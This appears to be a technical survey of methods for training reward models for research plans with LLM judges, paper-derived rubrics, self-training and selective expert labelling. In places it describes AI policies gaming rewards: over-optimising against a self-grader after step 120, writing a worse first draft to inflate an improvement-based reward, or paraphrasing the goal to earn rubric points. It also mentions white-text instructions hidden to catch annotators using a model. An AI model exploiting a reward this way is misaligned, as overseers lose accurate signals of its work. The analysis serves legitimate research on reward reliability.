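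Self-preference varies between models and tasks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured it in 20 models. Eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no clear bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. The effect remained after correcting for answer order and each judge's overall leniency, and hiding the models' names barely changed it.

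Some of this self-preference may be ordinary confusion, since a judge that got a problem wrong will tend to find its own wrong answer convincing and might be equally convinced by the same mistake from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. With that correction, the average self-preference almost vanished on mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The cause makes little difference when the judge's score is used as a reward, because a bad plan gets a high score either way.

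GRPO partly protects against a judge's bias towards model-written text, because all the plans in a group come from the same policy. If the bias adds the same bonus to every plan's score, subtracting the group mean removes it. The bias does harm when some plans in the group resemble the judge's own writing more than others, because training then pushes the policy towards that style. It also distorts comparisons with human work, since the judge could score the policy's plans above those of human researchers even when they are no better.

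A judge from another model family might reduce the problem. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own answers.

### How many labels a prompt is worth

Nobody seems to have measured how many expert labels of research a good prompt can replace. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gives an estimate for consumer choices, using a language model to predict what people would choose before it had seen any of their choices.

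Their method builds a *prior*, which in Bayesian statistics is a starting belief, written as a probability distribution, that later data revise. For a Swiss rail traveller, they gave the model a short profile and asked how many francs this person would pay to save an hour. They asked for francs because the coefficients in a choice model have no natural unit, just as reward scores have none. Each answer then becomes a coefficient. At 30 francs an hour, a minute of travel time counts half as much as a franc. If x_j lists the time, cost and other attributes of option j, and β holds the coefficients, the predicted probability of choosing j is

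$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_j}}{\sum_l e^{\beta \cdot x_l}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with β·x as the score. The language model's answers set the centre of a normal distribution over β, and the researchers fixed its width so that a few real choices could move the centre.

They tested the method on seven datasets about transport, cars, beer and credit cards. Before any choices were collected, the prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than one that assumed nothing. To find how much human data the prior could replace, they fitted statistical models to surveys of increasing size and noted when these models did better than the prior. They compared them mainly on log-loss, the same −log loss that trains a reward model. On log-loss, the prior matched models fitted to between about 6 and 40 people's answers, depending on the dataset. On accuracy, it matched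 models fitted to at most about six people's answers on every dataset except beer.

The prior was worth about 90 individual choices for the Swiss travellers (about ten people making nine choices each) and about 300 for the beer buyers. This is useful at the start, but with 25 or more people, the survey's own estimate of average preferences was at least as good as the language model's on every dataset.

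These figures may not carry over to research. A traveller's choice depends on a few attributes that the survey lists as numbers, so the language model only has to guess how much each one matters. A judge of research plans has to assess the attributes themselves, such as the quality of the controls, and SoundnessBench suggests that models do this badly. Experts can also be wrong about whether a method will work, a problem that doesn't arise when travellers say which train they prefer. Finally, training pushes the policy toward plans that the judge scores highly, whereas the trains in the survey don't change in response to the prior.

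However, one difference favors the prompted judge. Expert labels of research are noisy, and if each label provides little information, a trained reward model needs more of them to outperform a prompt. A judge with 59% pairwise accuracy might therefore be as useful as many raw labels, at least on the kinds of plan where its errors are not systematic.

Arcanjo and colleagues also put a person's past choices directly into the prompt and asked the language model to predict the next one. This was never significantly better than updating the prior with the same choices, and it was up to 18 points less accurate. Baig and colleagues similarly got mixed results when they added expert examples to their scoring instructions. Once a project has some labels, it may therefore be better to use them to fit a statistical correction to the judge's scores than to add them to the prompt.

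### What more samples can fix

More samples are the easiest way to spend money on a judge, and they help only with random errors. Suppose that each score is the plan's quality, plus a bias that is the same every time the judge reads that plan, plus noise that changes from sample to sample. If the bias varies between plans with standard deviation σ_b and the noise has standard deviation σ, the typical error after averaging n samples is

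$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With a bias of half a point and noise of one point, the error is 1.12 for a single sample, 0.71 for four and 0.56 for sixteen. It never falls below 0.5, however many samples the project takes.

Two judges with the same pairwise accuracy, say 60%, can therefore gain very different amounts from resampling. If one judge has a 60% chance of picking the better plan in every pair, a majority vote over nine samples raises its accuracy to 73%. If the other always picks the better plan in 60% of pairs and always picks the worse one in the rest, its accuracy stays at 60%. Running a judge twice on the same pairs shows which case it is closer to, without any labels. If it almost always repeats its verdict, averaging will help little.

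Averaging a judge's scores removes neither its leniency nor its bias toward fluent text. GRPO removes leniency that is equal for all plans, unless so many scores reach the top of the scale that the plans tie. It does not remove the bias toward fluent text, because some plans in a group read better than others. Averaging can even make this bias more influential. When the plans in a group are similar in quality, most of the spread left after averaging may come from bias, and GRPO scales that spread up to the same size as any other group's.

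Agreement between samples is also a poor guide to whether the judge is right. Arcanjo and colleagues asked their model for the same person's preferences eight times. Averaging the answers made the predictions slightly worse, and using their spread to measure uncertainty produced a prior far too confident to update well on real choices. The spread came from randomness in the model's word choice and had little to do with how much information the model had about the person.

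Using different models as judges can cancel biases they do not share. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and found that they scored identical stories differently. Sampling one of those models repeatedly would leave its bias in place, while averaging over several could reduce it. But all twelve models in SoundnessBench were better at approving sound proposals than at rejecting unsound ones, so a panel of all twelve would probably be lenient too.

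### Why start here anyway

The main reason to start with a prompted model is that experts would take too long to score the plans. A short training run of 200 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight plans per prompt, produces 25,600 plans. At the six minutes that TASTE researchers spent on a first reading, experts would need 2,560 hours to score them all, and the run would have to wait for their scores at every step. A language model can return those scores within minutes, even if it has to score each plan several times.

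Models are also better at some parts of reviewing than their rankings suggest. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors mostly preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid experts. A model could still find the right faults and weigh them wrongly when ranking papers. But wrong weights are easier to correct than missing knowledge, and a written review shows an expert where the judge went wrong.

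A project can easily correct this judge later if it stores every plan. It can then rescore them all when the instructions improve or a better model comes out, and use the first expert labels on plans where different judges disagree. But a policy already trained against the old judge keeps whatever behaviors that judge rewarded, so it is worth keeping the untrained policy and restarting from it when the judge changes substantially.

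## Rubrics taken from papers, with the model grading itself

A prompted judge has to work out what a sound plan for a given problem would include. A published paper contains much of that information, because its authors have already solved a version of the problem. Goel and colleagues at Meta turned papers into checklists and used the checklists to train a 30-billion-parameter model.

### From a paper to a goal and ten checks

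The team gave each paper to Llama-4-Maverick, which picked out up to three insights that seemed new to it. For each insight, it wrote a research goal describing the problem as the researchers had faced it, 15 rubric items that a valid plan should meet, and a reference solution summarizing what the researchers did. The team instructed it not to give the solution away in the goal and to leave out results, which no plan could predict. Claude 4 Sonnet then cut the 15 items to 10, scored the candidates and kept the best one from each paper.

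This produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICLR. The team built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

One goal is to design a system that keeps software tool documentation accurate so that language models can use the tools properly. Five of its ten rubric items repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The other five add new requirements. For example, the system should learn by trial and error, try varied ways of using each tool, and stop revising once successive versions barely differ.

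### How a plan becomes a reward

The policy, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal. The grader is a frozen copy of it, meaning that its weights stay as they were before training. It receives the goal, the plan, the ten items and the reference solution. It first lists the plan's weaknesses, a step the team added because models of this size were otherwise too lenient. Then, for each item, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines:

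1. It covers everything in the item.
2. It explains in specific detail how to do it.
3. It has no overlooked flaws.
4. It gives a convincing rationale.
5. It is no more costly or complex than necessary.
6. It raises no ethical problems.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

An item counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation at all. The reward is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{items satisfied}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - \text{format penalty}$$

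The penalty is 1 if the final plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. The team set the limit because plans grew much longer in early runs. A longer plan can cover more items, and language models tend to favour longer answers anyway. The penalty cancels any gain from extra length, so an 800-word plan that satisfies nine items gets −0.1, less than a short plan that satisfies none.

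Requiring a plan to meet all seven guidelines for each item makes the grading strict. A plan that met each guideline 90% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy only 48% of items on average.

For the documentation goal, the untrained model proposed to log every tool call, compare the logs with the documentation, and have a language model draft corrections. Three stronger models graded this plan with the same procedure. All three accepted that it updates the documentation repeatedly from real use, but failed it on trial and error because it only observes calls that happen anyway and never tries anything out. They disagreed about whether the plan was fully automated. It is described as needing no human annotation, yet it relies on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. Claude 4 Sonnet found no violation there, while GPT-5 marked the plan as inconsistent and Gemini 2.5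 Pro listed three violations. Claude counted four satisfied items and the other two models counted two each, so the plan would score 0.4 or 0.2, depending on the grader.

The trained model's plan adds a small language model that tries out tool calls and records what fails. All three graders accepted this as trial and error, and their totals rose to six, five and five.

### Why grading is easier than writing

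To satisfy the trial-and-error item, the policy has to come up with trial and error from the many features a plan could include. The grader is given the item and only has to check whether the plan satisfies it. Without the rubric, a model that left trial and error out of a plan would probably also miss the omission when grading. The rubric can make the same model better at grading plans than at writing them, so its scores can train the policy to do things it does not reliably do.

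The rubric helps with some guidelines more than others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between graders on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On machine-learning goals, pairs of the stronger graders reached a kappa of 0.57 to 0.59 on whether a plan covered an item, but only 0.20 to 0.25 on whether it did so efficiently. A rubric item specifies what the grader should look for, but not whether a simpler design would have worked.

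The team tested each part of the method by training a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B. Claude 4 Sonnet graded the results:

| Version | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 4B grader, KL penalty | 21.7% |
| Same, but the grader has no reference solution | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 30B grader, KL penalty | 23.3% |
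| Reinforcement learning, 30B grader, no KL penalty | 29.7% |
| Same, with only the general guidelines | 20.9% |
| Same, with only the specific rubric items | 19.8% |

Grading with only the general guidelines or only the specific items achieved about half of the full gain. The reference solution added less than two points. The larger grader also added less than two points, and some of that may have come from training for twice as long.

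A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting from the starting model, and is commonly used to protect against exploiting a flawed reward. Dropping it added 6.4 points. The team checked the resulting plans for signs of exploitation and found none.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference solutions word by word, made the model much worse. The share of rubric items it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, even though its prediction error on unseen reference solutions improved from 1.98 to 1.13. It had picked up the solutions' style, down to the same opening word, but started to miss requirements stated in the goal. The reference solutions themselves also satisfied only 24.1% of the items, because Llama-4-Maverick had left out many important details.

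### What the experts preferred

For the final check, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans that the 30B model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison, for a total of 225 hours. In a pilot, the team caught one annotator using a language model. They then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines so that they could tell from the response if someone had pasted the task into a model.

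| Criterion | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Better predicted outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall | 70.0% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The overall figure has a margin of 5.3 points. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. In the ICML 2026 version of the study, Goel and colleagues add that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

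The loss on feasibility is consistent with the grader's weakness in judging cost. In the documentation example, the trained model's plan runs a separate language-model agent for every tool, plus a knowledge graph and live experiments on users' calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the architecture as valid on the rubric item about scaling to many tools and faulted only its cost.

All three experts preferred the trained model on 31 of the 100 goals, and all three voted against it on 2. If each expert had independently preferred the trained model with a probability of 70%, all three would have chosen it on about 34 goals and rejected it on about 3. The experts therefore shared a general preference for the trained model, but showed little sign of agreeing on which goals were exceptions. The average over the 100 goals is informative even though the verdict on any one goal is mostly noise.

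This noise also limits how well any automatic judge could match the experts. The majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the majority of the experts 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.297. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement, since both groups usually chose the trained model. A judge that always chose it would have matched 70% of the individual expert judgements. The three models' vote is therefore a poor substitute for experts on single pairs. It did favour the trained model overall, as the experts did, and all three models found that the trained model's plans satisfied more rubric items.

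No experts checked the medical plans or those based on preprints. The evidence that these plans improved is a relative rise of 12–22% in the jury's rubric scores, but even a single judge's rubric scores can differ from its overall preferences. When Claude 4 Sonnet graded plans for medical goals, training raised the share of satisfied rubric items from 38.8% to 43.5%, but when it compared whole plans, it preferred the trained model's plan only 28.5% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did prefer the trained model's plans, so the medical result is plausible but much less secure than the machine-learning one.

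### The training curve after step 120

The self-graded score kept rising throughout training. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores for plans from the same run also rose at first, but began to diverge from the self-graded ones after about step 120. After step 140, specificity scores kept rising only under self-grading. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated those scores. Self-graded scores for cost improved while Claude's got worse. The team limited this over-optimisation by using the model from step 100.

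The run used batches of 64. If each batch held 64 goals, 100 steps covered 6,400 goals, slightly less than one pass through the training set. In that case, the team had not run out of papers, and training was limited by how long the reward stayed reliable.

Claude 4 Sonnet was a questionable choice of outside grader. When the team later compared the judges with the experts, Claude's overall preferences matched the expert majority only 50% of the time, against 75% for GPT-5. On single rubric items, it was far stricter than the experts, agreeing with at least 96% of their "violated" verdicts but only about a third of their "satisfied" ones. A grader that is too strict can still show that progress has stopped, as long as its strictness stays constant.

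The experts never saw plans from later in training, so we don't know whether they would have found the plans from step 200 worse, or when they would have said the plans began to get worse. Their judgments of feasibility suggest that the plans had already become less feasible by step 100.

### Where the human judgement came from

Although no expert labelled anything for training, the method depends on a great deal of human work. Researchers spent months on each of the 6,872 papers, and reviewers accepted them. The experts in the study rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, so the extraction kept much of what was useful in the papers.

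Peer review may matter less than whether a paper solved its problem, since the model trained on preprints also improved, and many of those papers had not been reviewed. However, the model trained on medical papers did even better on the preprint goals, and the team suspects this is because unreviewed papers are of lower quality. This transfer between fields also suggests that the models mainly learned general habits, such as being thorough and specific.

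A rubric taken from one paper can penalise a good plan that takes a different approach. In the documentation example, the item about stopping once successive versions barely differ describes one way to prevent endless revision, and a different stopping rule might work as well. Under the grading instructions, a plan did not need to match the reference solution, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still pointed to that solution when it failed the trained model's plan on this item. This is a serious limitation for a policy meant to find approaches that nobody has published.

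### Later systems built on the same idea

A rubric can also contain too little information beyond what the goal already gives. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify rubric items that could be inferred from the goal alone. These made up 31% of the items in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning set. Of the five items that GPT-5 credited to the trained model's documentation plan, four restate the goal. A policy might earn such points by paraphrasing the goal, although the guidelines against vague claims should make this harder. Checking stated requirements is also a legitimate part of judging a plan.

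Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.7% by writing each question from only a paper's aim and background, and drawing the reference answer from its methods and experiments. They also used the rubric in two training stages. First, a copy of the model that could see the rubric assigned probabilities to each next word of a plan, and the policy learned to match those probabilities without seeing the rubric. Then they trained the policy with GRPO, using the model's own grades against the rubric as the reward. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.7 to 35.9 with GRPO alone and to 38.6 with both stages. Supervised fine-tuning again lowered the average.

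An ablation in *PaperGym* raises doubts about how much the hidden content matters. *PaperGym* trained a small model with the first stage only, using rubrics that a language model had written from the question without seeing the paper's answer. The small model's score for innovation rose from 10.8 to 13.2, compared with 14.2 for the full rubrics. A project in a field with few papers could therefore try rubrics written from the question alone. But a language model both wrote the rubrics and graded the results, so the scores might be biased towards its own criteria for a good plan.

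Others have changed what the grader sees or returns. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInnovator*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,012 research ideas. Their grader sees the real paper's idea and scores each draft against the previous one, and the reward is the sum of the improvements. If the grader scores a draft the same way each time, the sum reduces to the last score minus the first:

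$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(s_k - s_{k-1}\right) = s_K - s_0$$

A policy can then raise its reward by writing a worse first draft. In *EvoIdeator* (2026), the grader scores each checklist item 0 or 1. For every 0, it must quote the faulty passage and suggest a fix, so the policy can learn which part of an idea to change.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a reward that compares each idea with later papers. The system retrieves five of these papers, a judge compares the idea with each one using a rubric for the topic, and the best match sets the score. Most scores were either 0 or at least 0.6, so whole groups could tie at zero. A small bonus for textual similarity to the nearest later paper breaks these ties. This reward favours ideas that researchers went on to pursue, which may not be the ones most worth pursuing.

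More recent work also monitors the grader during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger model from another family regrades the policy's answers every 20 steps, and the share of items that only the training grader accepts is a warning sign. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which an item counts only if three frontier models all accept it. Both methods keep the rubric fixed, so they can show that the grader is too lenient but not that the rubric is bad. Goel and colleagues' study could detect a bad rubric because the experts compared each pair of plans before they saw the rubric items.

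## Turning prompted outputs and a small seed set into training data

A language model can write thousands of research plans overnight, but experts may need a hundred hours to make a hundred comparisons. Training a reward model usually takes thousands of preference pairs, so most of the labels have to come from sources that take less expert time. Developers have four main options: have a judge model label pairs, build pairs whose order they already know, let a reward model label its own training data, or ask people only about the pairs that a model probably got wrong.

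Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from chat, summarisation, question answering or tables of socio-economic data. Xin and colleagues included some synthetic pairs in their training set for research ideas, but no one seems to have compared the four methods on research. A chat label costs less than a dollar, and a language model gets most chat pairs right. Neither is true of research plans, so the savings reported for chat may not carry over.

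### Letting a judge label the pairs

Anthropic introduced *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) in 2022. A model writes two outputs for each prompt, and a prompted judge picks the better one, often after seeing a few labelled examples. Developers then train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the judge's choices. The human seed set can consist of only the examples in the judge's prompt.

A reward model trained on a judge's labels can be useful even when the judge could score the plans itself, because the reward model takes much less compute to run and averages over the judge's random errors. If the judge favours plans with a control only slightly more often than chance, thousands of its labels will still reveal that preference. But the reward model also learns the judge's systematic errors, because averaging doesn't remove them.

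For chat, AI labels can replace human ones with little loss of accuracy. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, estimated that a label costs 67 cents from a person and 1.4 cents from GPT-4o. They started one reward model from human labels and another from GPT-4o's, then trained both further in the same way. The model that started from human labels reached 68.6% accuracy, and the one that started from GPT-4o's reached 67.6%.

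Adding AI labels to a large set of existing labels made reward models less accurate in *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). This happened in all twelve combinations of four small reward models and three datasets. One explanation that fits both results is that AI labels move a reward model's accuracy towards the labeller's own, which helps a weak reward model and hurts a good one. When the task is judging research, the AI labeller's accuracy is barely above guessing.

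### Building pairs with a known order

Researchers don't need a judge to compare two outputs if they know in advance which is better. The simplest way is to have a strong and a weak model answer the same prompt and label the strong model's answer as better. Another is to give one model two sets of instructions, one asking for a good answer and one for a bad answer.

In Shen and colleagues' method, RMBoost, a model first writes a response. The system then selects whether the second response should be better or worse, and the model rewrites the first one accordingly. The model's instructions define several aspects of quality, such as coverage and accuracy, and tell it to choose a few to change. In one example, the model summarised a Reddit post about parents whom a police officer had pressed into using an expensive tow truck. The worse version left out that the parents were already waiting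 for their own breakdown service.

This is how one of the four reward models did on question answering and Reddit summaries:

| Training pairs | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human labels | 63.7% | 74.6% |
| AI-labelled pairs only | 56.3% | 68.8% |
| RMBoost pairs only | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| Human labels + AI-labelled pairs | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Human labels + RMBoost pairs | 68.0% | 77.3% |

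Adding RMBoost pairs to the existing labels raised accuracy in all twelve cases, but RMBoost pairs alone always gave lower accuracy than the existing labels. The sets of existing labels held between 15,000 and 93,000 pairs, far more than a research project would have at the start. When Shen and colleagues replaced the definitions of quality with a plain request for a good or bad response, accuracy on question answering fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. Skipping a final check of the finished pairs lowered accuracy by about a point at most.

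The method trades wrong labels for unusual outputs. Training on synthetic pairs amounts to training on real ones with each labelled pair weighted by

$$\beta = \frac{P_{\text{synthetic}}(\text{pair, label})}{P_{\text{real}}(\text{pair, label})}$$

Suppose that experts would choose plan A over plan B 95% of the time, but a judge always chooses B. B would win this comparison 5% of the time in expert data and every time in the judge's data, so the wrong label gets a weight of 20. RMBoost makes fewer such mistakes because the model worsens a plan on purpose. However, it may produce plans that the policy would never write, which also makes β differ from 1.

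This second problem could be serious for research, because a model asked to worsen a plan may insert obvious flaws that a good prompted judge already catches. Training on those would add little. A project could instead ask experts to list the flaws they find in plans from its own policy, such as a baseline that is too weak or a metric that doesn't measure what is claimed, and then have a model insert each flaw into hundreds of other plans. An hour of expert time would then produce many more pairs than it does on TASTE.

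A reward model cannot learn from pairs of this kind how to weigh one quality against another. Removing the control from a plan makes it worse, whatever one values in research, but experts disagree about whether a novel, risky plan is better than a safe, dull one. The model can learn how experts weigh these qualities only from their own choices between such plans.

### Letting a reward model label its own data

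In self-training, a reward model fitted to the seed set labels new pairs, and the developers train it again on the labels it was most confident about. Huang and colleagues began with 15% of the human labels available for reward training, which on Anthropic's chat data comes to about 11,500 pairs. They then repeated three steps:

1. The reward model gives each answer in an unlabelled pair a score between 0 and 1.
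2. The system keeps pairs in which one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If too few pairs pass, it keeps those whose scores differ by more than 0.3, and if too few pass that test, it stops.
3. The reward model trains on the pairs kept so far, with its own preferences as labels.

For a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| Task | Seed set only | After self-training | All labels |
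|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic chat data | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Reddit summaries | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat, labelled by GPT-4) | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Stack Overflow answers | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

On the chat data, this cut the estimated labelling cost per pair from 67 cents to 10 cents. The first round gave the largest gain, 4.5 points on average. The second round added the least and made one model worse, perhaps because it mostly supplied more of the same easy pairs.

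Self-training adds no new information about what people prefer. Its gains probably came from the underlying language model, which already contained a good deal of information about answer quality that the seed set was not enough to bring out. That would explain why the gain was small on Stack Overflow, where training on the seed set alone worked as well as training on the full data. It also suggests that self-training will help less on research plans, because current models seem to contain less information about what makes a plan good.

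Huang and colleagues give a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, assuming that the first reward model and its confident labels are each right more than half the time. But the proof also assumes that training on such labels cannot hurt. A reward model that is right 70% of the time could well get worse if it trained on labels that were right 55% of the time, and one of their models got worse in the second round.

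Even the assumption that the reward model beats chance is hard to check at a cold start. Distinguishing 55% accuracy from guessing takes about 400 expert-labeled pairs, by the two-standard-error rule used for label splits. With a seed set of 100, a project could run several rounds of self-training on a reward model that was no better than chance without detecting it.

### Choosing which pairs people label

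People can also label only the pairs the machine is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label a whole dataset and trained a reward model on those labels. It then sorted the pairs by how far the reward model scored GPT-4o's choice above the other answer. At the bottom were pairs where the reward model scored the other answer higher, even though it had trained on GPT-4o's label. Those labels are more likely to be mistakes because they contradict the general pattern in the data.

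The system automatically reversed the lowest-ranked labels and sent the pairs ranked just above them to people to label. For the next round, it combined the human labels, each repeated four times, with the machine labels it rated most reliable, and left out many of the doubtful ones in between. It ran these rounds on a quarter of the data, and the final reward model then labelled the rest.

People labelled 6% of the chat pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500). Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on chat and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries. The gain per human label was 16 times what labelling randomly chosen pairs gave on chat, and 5 times on summaries. A chat model trained on the resulting labels beat the model it started from in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for one trained on all the human labels and 49.2% for one trained only on GPT-4o's labels.

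An ablation supports the view that self-training cannot add information. Without human labels, five rounds of the same procedure raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7% on chat and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries.

The reported results probably overstate how well the method works, because Xu and colleagues used labels from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and cleaned them first. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label that differed from its prediction, which was 25% of the labels for chat and 20% for summaries. This made the labels unusually easy for a reward model to predict. Experts comparing research plans would be much less consistent, especially on the hard pairs that this method selects, so a project could spend its most expensive hours on the least informative labels.

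Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a more exact rule for choosing pairs. For each pair, their method estimates the gap g between the two scores and a margin of error w. If the interval from g − w to g + w lies entirely above or below zero, the winner is clear. Otherwise the method asks people about the pair with the largest value of

$$w - |g|$$

For example, a pair with a gap of 2.0 and a margin of 1.5 gets −0.5, because the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and the winner is already clear. A pair with a gap of 0.3 and a margin of 0.8 gets 0.5, so it goes to a labeller. Selecting by margin alone would have picked the first pair.

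This rule can need far fewer labels than an older method that spreads its labels almost evenly. If d pairs have nothing in common, and one has a gap of ε while the rest have gaps of 1, the older method needs on the order of d/ε² labels and this rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 labels against 110, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun prove a general bound on the number of labels for a related but more complicated algorithm, and the bound depends on how close the pairs in the dataset are.

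They tested the simple rule on Anthropic's chat data, choosing 50 pairs at a time and using a reward model that was a linear function of fixed text features. The rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other selection methods. It also did best when they used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers, but its lead over the next-best method was small and not always distinguishable from zero.

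Their theory aims to get every pair right, including near-ties, and a pair with a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² labels to settle. A research project has little reason to collect that many labels. When experts disagree with each other on most of the remaining pairs, the project should stop labelling them and write new plans.

These selection rules depend on a reward model that is already somewhat accurate. Reviewing earlier work in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025) note that random selection often beats such rules when there are very few labels. They started with no labels, using tables describing bank clients, football players, countries, households and students. Their method finds the direction along which the rows of a table vary most, ranks the rows along it, and trains a first model on that ranking. This model was right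 on 79–87% of test pairs before receiving any expert labels. The method then asked a simulated expert about 50 to 800 pairs, and its model remained more accurate than models that had started untrained.

The method works because many columns in such tables correlate with wealth or success. Research plans probably differ most in topic, length and style, so the same method would rank them by something irrelevant to their quality. A prompted judge is a more plausible source of the first ranking for research.

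### A human-checked core for 26 million pairs

The largest project to combine these ideas is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a family of reward models. The project began with an existing set of 80,000 preference pairs and public pairs from more than 40 sources. Annotators checked some of these pairs to form a "gold" set. They used search engines, ran code and consulted language models, but made the final decisions themselves.

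The team then repeated a loop eight times. They trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold set. They retrieved eight similar unlabelled pairs for each gold pair the model got wrong, and somewhat fewer for each one it got right with low confidence. Several language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar gold pairs as examples. The loop produced about a million pairs.

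After that, the process ran without people. A public pair could stay if the reward model agreed with its existing label. If not, language models judged it again using gold examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further. The process kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks of chat, reasoning, coding and safety. The best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%.

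On an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve the reward model over training on the seed data alone. When the added pairs were filtered and corrected, accuracy kept rising, and 290,000 of them were enough to beat the earlier model.

Liu and colleagues also compared ways of labelling in the first round of the loop. Labels from language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Showing the models similar gold pairs added another 0.9 points. Human labels raised the score by 2.3 points, but the machine labels were much cheaper, so the gold examples were still a good use of human work.

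However, the benefit of human labels depended on what the annotators were given. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. With a description of what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1, and with the full set of tools and instructions it was 3.2. A research project might get more from its experts by giving them a literature search and a summary of each plan's claims, which could prevent some of the misreadings seen on TASTE. Experts still couldn't find out from a search whether an untried experiment will work.

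### An example with 100 expert pairs

Suppose a project has 100 expert-labelled pairs of research plans, and the labels are right 87% of the time, the rate implied by TASTE's final set. A model writes two plans for each of 2,000 other research goals, and a judge with 60% accuracy labels these pairs, getting about 800 wrong.

If the judge's errors were independent, each of its labels would be worth (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, of a perfect label. The 2,000 machine labels would then be worth 80 perfect labels, and the 100 expert labels about 54. Adding the machine labels would more than double the project's information at almost no cost.

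A bias in the judge changes this result. Suppose one plan is much more elaborate than the other in half of the pairs. The judge picks the elaborate plan 70% of the time, while experts, who worry about feasibility, pick it 45% of the time. Among these pairs, elaborate plans then win 700 of 1,000 labelled by the judge and about 22 of 50 labelled by experts. Even if the project counts each expert label four times, as Xu and colleagues did, elaborate plans win 66% of the weighted total. The reward model learns to give them a bonus of about 0.65, although the experts' choices imply a penalty of 0.2.

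Self-training would make this worse. When the reward model labels new pairs whose plans are otherwise similar, it picks the more elaborate plan almost every time. A preference that held in 66% of the training pairs then holds in almost all of these new pairs, and keeping only the confident labels strengthens it further.

The bias also affects which pairs go back to the experts. The reward model now disagrees with the judge mostly where the judge chose the simpler plan, so some of the judge's correct labels look like mistakes. Automatically reversing the most suspicious labels would make many correct labels wrong. Where the judge wrongly chose the elaborate plan, the reward model makes the same error, so those pairs are not flagged and no expert sees them.

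It would be better to use 40 more expert labels on 20 pairs where the reward model and the judge disagree and 20 random pairs where they firmly agree. If the experts reject the shared verdict on half of the second group, this would show that the reward model and the judge share a bias, and researchers could look for what the rejected plans have in common. Xu and colleagues made a similar check on less than 0.1% of their pairs, which could be over a hundred pairs in their chat dataset but would be at most two here.

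Once the researchers have found the bias, they can change the judge's instructions and relabel all 2,000 pairs for a few dollars. Collecting enough expert labels to outweigh the judge's biased labels would be slower.

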